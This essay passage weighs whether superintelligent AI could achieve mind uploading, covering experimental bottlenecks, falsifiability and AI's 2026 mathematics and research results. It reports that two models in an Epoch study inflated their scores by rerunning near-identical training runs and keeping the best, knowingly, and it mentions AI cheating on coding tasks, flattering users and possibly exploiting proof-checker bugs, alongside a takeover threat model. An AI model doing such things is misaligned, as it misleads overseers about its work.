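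Better design reduces the number of rounds that must happen one after another, which may make it the most powerful of the four. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on choosing and analysing the most useful ones. Amodei says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. In a standard trial, a drug with ten times the effect needs roughly a hundredth as many patients.

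However, the remaining experiments still have to run at their natural speed. Patients in a smaller trial do not recover or relapse any sooner. Amodei concedes that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe, they might not know by then that they had done so.

Robots remove the delays that people cause. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes research that stalls while someone analyses the data, plans the next experiment or arranges to use equipment elsewhere. It suggests that if AI agents and robots did all of this, drug discovery could take weeks instead of years, and science might speed up a hundredfold. Under the speed-up formula, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the steps that nobody can hurry take up no more than 1% of the original time.

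Automation seems unlikely to remove the delays in much of biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports that automated laboratories schedule their work around the growth rates of cells but do not change those rates. The speed of enzymes sets a similar limit. Somebody also has to build the robots before they can save any time.

Fields with little physical work should benefit first. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will accelerate sooner because checking a result there seldom requires an experiment. For a project such as uploading, the four proposals together would probably remove most delays caused by people and many of the experiments that teach researchers little. A scanner would still need time to image a brain, although a better one might need less.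 A first flight to another star is harder to speed up because the test lasts as long as the journey.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the trends they describe continue, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because models become cheaper to run and companies keep adding computing power. Once AI systems together match the world's human researchers, AI research effort would soon far exceed human effort, even if it grew much more slowly.

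Their calculation accounts for the fact that progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the remaining ideas get harder to find and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. On this basis, they find that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

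This leaves a lot of room for error, but it treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the problem, and in a footnote they try a different model, in which AI first does the work that can be done in parallel and then waits for experiments that must be run one after another. In this model, multiplying research effort by ten million makes technology improve by about 20% a year, only just above the roughly 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that with serial experiments the case "no longer seems clear".

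Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. This is a reasonable defence of their forecast, but uploading needs progress in particular kinds of brain research, and better mathematics would not make up for missing measurements. They also expect slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive. A century's worth of overall progress could therefore happen in a decade without anyone being uploaded.

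### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Both sides so far have assumed that AI will become superintelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions whether AI that improves itself would become vastly more intelligent than people as quickly as the hypothesis's proponents expect. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude beyond it.

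Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he thinks proponents have supplied very little. His strongest evidence is that research productivity has fallen. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in far more labour and money as the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. He sees no reason why research into AI should escape this pattern, since the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever is looking for them.

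He adds that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement, for the same reason that a project can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. New hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This argument is weaker than it looks. On the Elo scale used for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its growth looks linear or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

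Thorstad also finds a gap in Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Turing with an average person. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even if a small advantage in design ability made a huge difference then, it might not after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example may reflect design skill more than intelligence.

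MacAskill and Moorhouse answer several of these points, though not in reply to Thorstad. They describe a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing new factories. They agree that most inventions don't set off such a loop. The first successful office photocopier, in 1959, probably helped its makers develop the next one slightly faster, but had no further effect of this kind. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, over many doublings. They cite estimates that software has generally met this condition, and conclude that the chance of accelerating progress is roughly even. Their argument allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but the estimates come from past software, and Thorstad questions whether the pattern would continue through many more rounds.

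Thorstad also asked proponents to name a plausible measure of AI performance that consistently grows exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models can generally complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Task length is the time human experts need, and it had been doubling about every seven months. This measure suits the purpose better than a chess rating because long research tasks are close to what self-improvement would require.

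Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but the median AI researcher surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

Even if Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion is right, superintelligence could still arrive slowly. By his figures, intelligence that grew 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. Either rate would lead to machines far more intelligent than people without an explosion. The difference matters most to anyone paying a company to preserve their brain in the hope of being uploaded because, as Thorstad points out, a longer wait makes it more likely that the preservation will fail or the company will go out of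 business.

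## Whether the claims can be falsified

Waiting cannot refute the claim that minds will someday be uploaded. If nobody has uploaded one by 2100, a proponent can say that it will take until 2200. Some critics therefore call the claim unfalsifiable and think this settles the matter before anybody looks at the neuroscience, but only some versions of the claim are unfalsifiable.

### Three forms of the claim

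In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity met this criterion because it implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, and astronomers who looked for the effect in 1919 might have found nothing.

By Popper's criterion, a claim that something exists somewhere cannot be falsified. One of his examples is the statement that there is a compound that cures cancer completely and without ill effects. Finding the compound would prove the statement true, but no number of failed compounds would refute it, because the next one might work. Such a statement becomes refutable when it is limited to a place and a time. For example, nobody can refute the claim that somewhere there is a pearl ten times larger than the next largest pearl, but if the claim is that this box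 now holds two pearls, one ten times the size of the other, opening the box could refute it.

The claim that AI will one day upload a human mind has the same form as the claim about the cure, except that the time is unlimited rather than the list of compounds. One success would verify it, provided observers could tell a real upload from a good imitation, but no failure would falsify it because there would always be more time to try.

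Popper pointed out that a claim can be testable when its negation is not. "There is no perpetual motion machine" is testable, since one working machine would refute it, but "there is a perpetual motion machine" is not. By the same logic, the claim that AI will never upload a mind is falsifiable, while the claim that it will one day do so is not. This test therefore favours the sceptic, even though the sceptic may know no more about brains than the proponent does.

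Adding a date makes the proponent's claim falsifiable. If the claim is that AI will upload a human mind by the end of 2045, anyone can check it on the first day of 2046. But forecasters often add conditions that can excuse a missed date. Hassabis attached "if everything goes well" to his 2030 date for colonizing the galaxy, so if no ship has left by 2031, he can say that something went wrong. A forecaster can also honestly replace a missed date with a later one, but the new date needs its own evidence.

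The conditional claim "If people build a superintelligence, it will upload a human mind" is false only if people build one and it does not upload anybody. Nothing can refute this claim until a superintelligence exists, which may never happen. The same is true of the opposite claim, that a superintelligence would never manage an upload.

Even after a superintelligence is built, the claim cannot be tested unless its proponent sets a deadline, such as ten years from the day the first superintelligence starts work. Without one, the proponent could always say that the machine needs more time.

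| Claim | What would verify it | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will one day upload a human mind | One successful upload by AI | Nothing |
| AI will upload a human mind by the end of 2045 | An upload by then | No upload by then |
| If people build a superintelligence, it will upload a human mind | A superintelligence that uploads somebody | Nothing, because there is no deadline |
| If people build a superintelligence, it will upload a human mind within ten years | A superintelligence that uploads somebody within ten years | A superintelligence that works for ten years without an upload |
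| AI will never upload a human mind | Nothing | One successful upload by AI |

The fourth claim is probably closest to what proponents mean by "soon". It is falsifiable in principle, but nobody can test it today.

### Prophecy and future knowledge

Popper thought scientific predictions were normally conditional, so the conditional form is not a trick for avoiding refutation. A physicist says that water will boil if somebody heats it enough. A doctor who tells a patient to expect a rash seems to be making an unconditional prediction, but it rests on a diagnosis of scarlet fever and the conditional prediction that people who have scarlet fever develop this rash.

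Popper contrasted such predictions with "unconditional historical prophecies", which are claims about what will happen that don't rest on any tested conditional. He was thinking mainly of Marxism, whose followers asked why social scientists should not predict revolutions when astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Popper answered that eclipses can be predicted so far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Modern societies do neither, partly because new discoveries keep putting them in unprecedented situations.

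On this view, "uploading will arrive by 2045" is a prophecy, whereas "if people build a superintelligence, it will achieve uploading" has the form of a scientific prediction. But doctors can base predictions about scarlet fever on the many cases they have seen, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The conditional claim about uploading therefore has to rest on a more general theory of what intelligence can do, and that theory also needs to be tested.

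Proponents often look to trends for support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought this was a mistake because a trend, unlike a scientific law, which holds everywhere, is a fact about one stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. He gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. Moore's law is another such trend. Popper accepted that trends are useful to know about, but a forecast based on one also needs a reason to think that the conditions behind it will last.

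Popper also made a more ambitious argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blogger naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can scientifically predict how scientific knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. He defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a neuroscientist could explain today exactly how to read memories from a preserved brain, the method would already be part of today's knowledge. Popper said he could also prove that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results, which would apply to a superintelligence too.

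Popper limited this conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge. Uploading is one of them, since its proponents agree that it needs knowledge nobody has yet. However, his argument is much stronger against predicting *what* people will discover than against predicting *that* they will discover something. Leonardo da Vinci could not describe a working aeroplane, but he had good reason to think that people could fly, because birds do. The brain is only partial evidence that uploading is possible, because no animal has ever moved its mind into another body.

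The argument also applies to sceptics. Anyone who says that no AI will ever find a way to upload people is predicting future knowledge, and by Popper's reasoning has no scientific basis for doing so.

In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's distinction between prophecy and "technological prediction" to the singularity. A technological prediction tells people what they would have to do to get a certain result. Saying that a typhoon is coming is prophecy, while saying how to build a shelter that would survive one is technological prediction. Silcox places speculation about the singularity between the two. People expect human ingenuity to produce the singularity, which makes it sound like engineering. But they also regard it as the point after which humans will never be able to understand what happens, and no engineer can give instructions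 for that.

Claims about uploading can fall on either side of the line Silcox draws. "A scan that records these features of a brain will preserve its memories" is a technological prediction, and researchers could start testing it on animals. "Superintelligence will bring uploading" includes no steps that anyone could follow. Silcox thinks that imagining life alongside superior machines requires us to be even more sceptical than Popper was about how well people understand their own history.

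### Undefined terms

A deadline can test a prediction only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that predictions about the singularity can never be declared wrong, because nobody has set out clear criteria for identifying runaway AI or a test for whether it is under way. In his words, "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable." He adds that vagueness suits journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price.

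The 2026 dispute over whether the singularity had begun supports his view, because no measurement could have settled it while the two sides meant different things by "singularity".

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, rejects the charge that the idea of a singularity is incoherent. He finds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. These features show that the accounts describe related things, but they don't provide a test, because Eden does not say how much acceleration is enough or how sharp the discontinuity must be. He also finds that the word covers two very different scenarios: machines become superintelligent, or people do by merging with technology. A forecaster who predicted "the singularity" could claim success in either case.

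Uploading is better defined, and the main difficulty is judging whether a given copy meets the definition. DeBoer's objection applies more strongly to "superintelligence", the other half of the conditional claim. Suppose a company announces a superintelligence in 2040 and it has not uploaded anyone by 2050. A critic would say the claim has failed, but a proponent could answer that the machine was not a superintelligence, since a real one would have succeeded.

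This reply would make the claim true by definition and therefore uninformative. A superintelligence is defined only by comparison with people, and a machine could easily meet that standard without uploading anybody. To keep the conditional claim testable, proponents would have to agree in advance on how to recognise a superintelligence, using tasks other than those they predict it will perform.

### Belief as faith

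Some critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. Eden lists several, including Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who wrote *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic*. Fideism is the view that people may hold a belief on faith, without rational argument or evidence. Bringsjord and his co-authors examined the grounds for believing in momentous events that are far off in time and unseen, such as the miracles of Christianity. They found that belief in the singularity rests neither on a sound argument from accepted premises nor on adequate observations. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen, and its arrival would not refute their criticism, which is about whether people have good grounds to expect it.

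Calling the claim an article of faith is harsher than calling it unfalsifiable, and harder to justify. Chalmers's premises may be false, but a reader can challenge them one at a time, and people don't usually treat articles of faith that way. The description does fit the belief of someone who just trusts that a superintelligence will take care of everything.

The philosopher of religion John Hick gave a more useful comparison in 1960. He imagined two people walking along the same road, one who believes it leads to a Celestial City and one who believes it leads nowhere. Nothing they meet on the way settles the question, and they don't expect different things around the next bend. But when they turn the last corner, it will be clear which of them was right. Hick used the story to argue that belief in God makes a genuine claim about the world, because experience after death could verify it,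 although if there is no life after death, nobody could ever find that out.

He compared this to the claim that the decimal expansion of pi contains three sevens in a row. A calculation could verify the claim by finding them, but a failed search could never refute it, because the sevens might appear in later digits. They do appear within the first 2,000 digits, so the claim is true.

The claim that "AI will one day upload a human mind" has the same logic as Hick's road, except that other people could observe the uploading and the experiments and failures that came before it. Hick's walkers have no evidence until the last corner, whereas neuroscientists can find out along the way whether a particular scan misses something essential. The comparison is closest for a person whose brain is in storage, who may wake up and learn that uploading works but will not find out if it never does.

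### Predictions about earlier systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In November 2025, they answered critics who say that the founders' work will destroy the world. Their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

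Barnett and his co-authors say that predictions about a superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and no testable ones about earlier systems. The book's thesis is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a superintelligence that left people unharmed would contradict it, but it provides no test that anyone can use before a superintelligence exists.

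They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events after the fact. They say the two men foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy these would be to make friendly, yet have always said that the new evidence was compatible with their views. Popper made a similar complaint about Marxists. He thought they had started with a testable theory, then rescued it from failed predictions until nothing could count against it.

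The accusation is not entirely fair to the book. Its online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour by existing AI that Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts, such as cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too, so the list is better evidence of humanlike drives than of alien ones. The two sides can argue about what this evidence means only because the theory has some connection to present systems. But the behaviour won't settle the argument if it fits both theories about equally well.

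They criticize a prediction of doom and do not discuss uploading. DeBoer thinks that the utopian scenario is "essentially the same prediction", and logically he is right. A pleasant forecast is no easier to test than a terrible one if it says only what a superintelligence will do and not what weaker AI should do first.

Bostrom's 2003 forecast of uploading is open to the charge that it can't be falsified, because he derived it from what a superintelligence would be and made no predictions about the research abilities of weaker systems. The charge applies much less to Amodei. He expects powerful AI to make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often as people do, and biologists would notice whether this was happening long before anyone was ready to attempt an upload.

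People who promise that AI will achieve feats such as mind uploading have less excuse for leaving out tests that could be run sooner than people who warn that AI will kill everybody. Anyone who waits to see whether the warning is right will learn the answer too late to use it, so those who give it can reasonably ask others to act on incomplete evidence. Waiting to see whether AI achieves uploading is safe by comparison, although people whom earlier uploading might have saved will die in the meantime.

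Yudkowsky and Soares discount evidence from current AI systems because they think a method that works on AI too weak to resist correction may fail on AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap between the two is so sharp, since most technologies develop gradually.

Believers in uploading could likewise argue that a superintelligence would think in ways no present system does, so the failures of today's AI in neuroscience are not evidence of what a superintelligence could achieve. But by the same reasoning, the successes of today's AI are not evidence either, and Hassabis could not treat AlphaFold as a proof of concept.

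An endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, as defenders of long-range forecasts sometimes point out. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. However, physicists can be this confident because they have measured the decay of vast numbers of similar atoms. A person who understands an endpoint well can usually say something about the path, too. For example, an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where in the sky to look for it next month.

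### Testing theories against each other

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, has argued that a single theory should not be called "unfalsifiable," because theories are testable only against each other. In his view, two theories are testable if people expect to find evidence that would shift their confidence from one to the other. If both predict the same observations for the next twenty years, neither is testable against the other during that time, and it makes no sense to criticize only one of them as untestable.

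He used this to defend people who predict an AI catastrophe. Many of their opponents once thought that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. The pessimists made many testable predictions that set their view apart from that one, and he thinks events have been proving the pessimists right. But neither the pessimists nor the optimists who expect equally powerful but harmless AI have so far made testable predictions that would distinguish their views from each other.

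Suppose, for example, that one forecaster thinks a measure of AI ability will start at 1 and double every year without limit, while another thinks it will follow an S-shaped curve and level off at 1,000. After three years, the first expects a score of 8 and the second expects 7.9. Hardly any measurement could tell these forecasts apart, and it would be silly to call just one of them unscientific. After ten years, the first expects 1,024 and the second about 506, which a measurement could easily tell apart.

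In the same discussion, another participant objected that falsifiability is not symmetric, using the second coming of Jesus as an example. The theory that Jesus will never return would be refuted if he returned tomorrow, but the theory that he will return cannot be falsified over any finite period. Popper drew the same distinction when he compared the claim that a perpetual motion machine exists with the law that rules such machines out.

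Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects a return must give some probability, however small, to it happening tomorrow. Each day without a return is then slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would nearly refute it. The disagreement is largely about the meaning of "falsifiable". His critic used the word in its ordinary sense, that some possible observation would logically contradict the claim, while Kokotajlo was asking whether an observation should change anyone's mind. The critic is right about the definition, but Kokotajlo's question is more useful to someone deciding how much to rely on a forecast.

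The objection does identify a weakness in claims about what AI *can* do. The same participant interpreted an essay that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2007 as making several such claims, including that an AI can be charismatic and that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Even a century of failure at both would not prove either claim false. Someone who makes such a claim deserves some credit if it comes true, but less than someone who also named the year.

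Kokotajlo's approach also makes it easier to choose which opposing view to test a claim about uploading against. Progress in AI counts against the view that machines would never do serious science, but it doesn't refute Kelly, who expects very capable AI and thinks that experiments will still limit how fast science advances. To test a proponent's view against Kelly's, researchers would need to measure how much sooner AI finishes work that depends on slow experiments.

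### Untestable claims that may be true

Popper thought an unfalsifiable claim could be meaningful and even true. He listed ancient atomism, which was untestable for most of its history, among the myths that later became important to science. He also thought it reasonable to reject some claims that nobody can refute, such as the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases when spoken in the proper way. Nobody can try every possible formula and pronunciation, but what people know about disease counts against it.

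The claim that AI will one day upload a mind is much more plausible than the claim about the Latin formula. Nothing known about brains or computers rules uploading out, and much of what is known suggests that it is possible. The fact that the claim can't be falsified is therefore a poor reason to believe that uploading will never happen, though it is a better reason not to count each year that passes without a refutation as support.

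Popper suggested that even when people cannot test a theory, they can ask whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, and whether it does so better than other theories or has "merely shifted the problem". Saying that a superintelligence will work out uploading shifts the problem from how to record and run a particular person's mind to how to build a superintelligence. It also leaves open what the machine would have to measure, build and wait for.

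Scientists also don't drop a good theory every time a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a critic of Popper, used the discovery of Neptune to show this. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Two astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. An observer in Berlin found it there. Lakatos argued that if the observer had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or suggested that an asteroid belt was hiding the planet.

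By this standard, a forecaster who adjusts a theory of AI after a missed date is doing what good scientists do, but the astronomers' adjustment was easier to test. An observer could use it to work out where to point his telescope. Moving the arrival of uploading from 2045 to 2060 saves the forecast but doesn't identify a new observation that would test it.

### What ten years without an upload would show

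The size of the effect Kokotajlo describes depends on how definite the theory is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that uploading will come and a 50% chance that it never will. Ten years then pass without an upload. If uploading is never going to come, ten such years were certain. If it is going to come, they had some probability S, which depends on how soon the theory expects success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that uploading will come:

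0.5 × S / (0.5 × S + 0.5 × 1) = S / (S + 1).

If the theory implies a 10% chance of uploading in each year that it has not yet happened, the chance of ten years passing without it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. After ten such years, the probability that uploading will come falls from 50% to 26%. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the chance of ten years without uploading is about 0.90, and the probability falls only to 47%.

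| What the theory says | After 10 years without an upload | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance each year | 26% | 0.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% chance each year | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| No chance until a superintelligence exists, and none exists yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If fifty years pass without mind uploading, someone who expected it soon should be close to giving up that belief. Someone who expected it at some point in the next few centuries has much less reason to change their mind, because they never predicted it would happen quickly. But they also can't use that longer prediction to tell a customer that an upload is likely within the next few decades.

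Popper distrusted this way of using probability. A 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century and 99% over about 460 years, so "Uploading will happen one day" can seem very probable just because it sets no deadline. Popper preferred more specific claims, which are less likely to be true, because they are easier to test. In the example, years without success lower the probability only because "never" was given a 50% chance at the start. Someone who ruled out "never" from the start would stay just as confident however long they waited, and would only keep moving the expected date.

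The last row of the table shows the conditional claim. If uploading has no chance until a superintelligence exists, both theories imply no upload before that point, so S is 1 and the probability stays at 50% however many years pass. The absence of uploads might still count against a separate claim about when superintelligence will arrive.

Before a superintelligence exists, evidence for or against the claim that it would lead to uploading has to come from events that proponents and sceptics predict differently. Suppose a proponent says that weaker AI has an 80% chance of reaching a certain milestone in brain research by 2030 if superintelligence would lead to uploading, and a sceptic says the chance is 40% if it would not. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance should raise that to 67% if AI reaches the milestone by then, and lower it to 25% if it does not. If the proponent and the sceptic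 had both said 80%, neither result would change the probability.

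## How AI has done on problems that had defeated people

The best evidence so far of what a superintelligence could do is what weaker AI has already done. In 2026 AI settled, or helped settle, three famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It has done much worse in research that depends on experiments.

### A list of feats from 2007

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that people underrate what an artificial mind could do. The reader who found unfalsifiable claims in it about what an AI "can" do listed seven. The table uses that reader's wording, and anyone can check which of the claims have come true.

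| An AI can... | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| do interesting things over the internet without a robot body | Done. AI agents write software and use websites. |
| get money | Partly done. AI's work earns a lot of money, but for the people and companies that own the AI. |
| be charismatic | Done, at least for the users who treat chatbots as friends or partners. |
| send a ship to Mars | Not done. People have sent spacecraft there since the 1960s, but no AI has run such a project. |
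| invent a grand unified theory of physics | Not done. No such theory has experimental confirmation. |
| prove the Riemann hypothesis | Done in November 2026, with a mathematician guiding the AI. |
| cure obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity | Not done. |

The physics item is hard to score because people have already invented grand unified theories, which treat three of the four fundamental forces as aspects of one. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest in 1974. It implied that protons very occasionally decay, but physicists who monitored huge underground tanks of water in the 1980s did not see decays at the predicted rate. Even if an AI wrote down a better theory today, physicists might still have to wait years for a detector to show whether it was right.

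### The proofs of 2026

Experts can take months to check a long proof, and AI can now write proofs faster than anyone can read them. Mathematicians get around this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs explicitly enough that a computer can check every step.

The year's results began in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first fairly famous problem to be resolved this way. Much bigger results followed in the autumn.

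**Navier–Stokes, 8 September.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's agents proved that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that they took 88 hours. Live Science reported that there were about 10,000 agents, which amounts to roughly 100 years of agent time.

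The agents built on earlier human research, and how much they owed to it is disputed. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, nevertheless called OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result. They had used AI heavily to write a proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force, but the readable version was still incomplete, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

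Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to any large number *x* is never much bigger than the square root of *x*.

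Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude for months. He began with an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, by his account, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). This was a very different way of working from OpenAI's in October, when the company released several hundred results at once, most of them from a single prompt. (Counts of the release range from 377 to 706.)

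The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and nothing else. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres reports, so Alpöge did not publish one. It took the Lean community a day to certify the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
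2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check guards against bugs, since a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others. This check mattered more in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He still wrote a new checker, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

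A 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI went online within hours of Alpöge's proof. At least one expert had already been reading it for months. The mathematician who posted it reported about eight hours later that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

**The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, 4 December.** This conjecture was false. It said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Two spaces match continuously if they are linked by a reversible map that is continuous in both directions, and smoothly if the map can also be made smooth in both directions. The function y = x³, for example, is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is not, because its slope is infinitely steep at zero. Refuting the conjecture required a space that matches the sphere continuously but has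 no map to it that is smooth in both directions. Nobody can check every possible map, so the usual approach is to find an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs.

In six papers, an internal OpenAI model gave two arguments that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean has checked a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. The other argument uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted but cautioned that this argument might be "nonsense", since it had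 no Lean proof yet.

Grigori Perelman had already proved the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was also a Millennium problem. Four of the seven therefore remain wholly or partly open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" part of the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An answer would settle whether the travelling salesman problem has a fast exact method.

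### Work that needs experiments

If AI were to take over an experimental science, machine learning would be a likely place to start, because its experiments run on computers and AI companies badly want to automate it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch wanted to know whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It chose two models that had never seen the paper on that method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

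Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% under a more generous scoring. However, its method also made training much slower, and the improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the longer report Owen (2026) published under the same title, and Owen and Bye count this as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their own reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Picking the best run inflates the score because training is partly random. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average be nearly two standard deviations above its mean.

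Newer models failed to match the human paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Fable 5 also failed to match them when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models were short of skill in carrying out research, as well as ideas.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days to answer the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tried six models on real office tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

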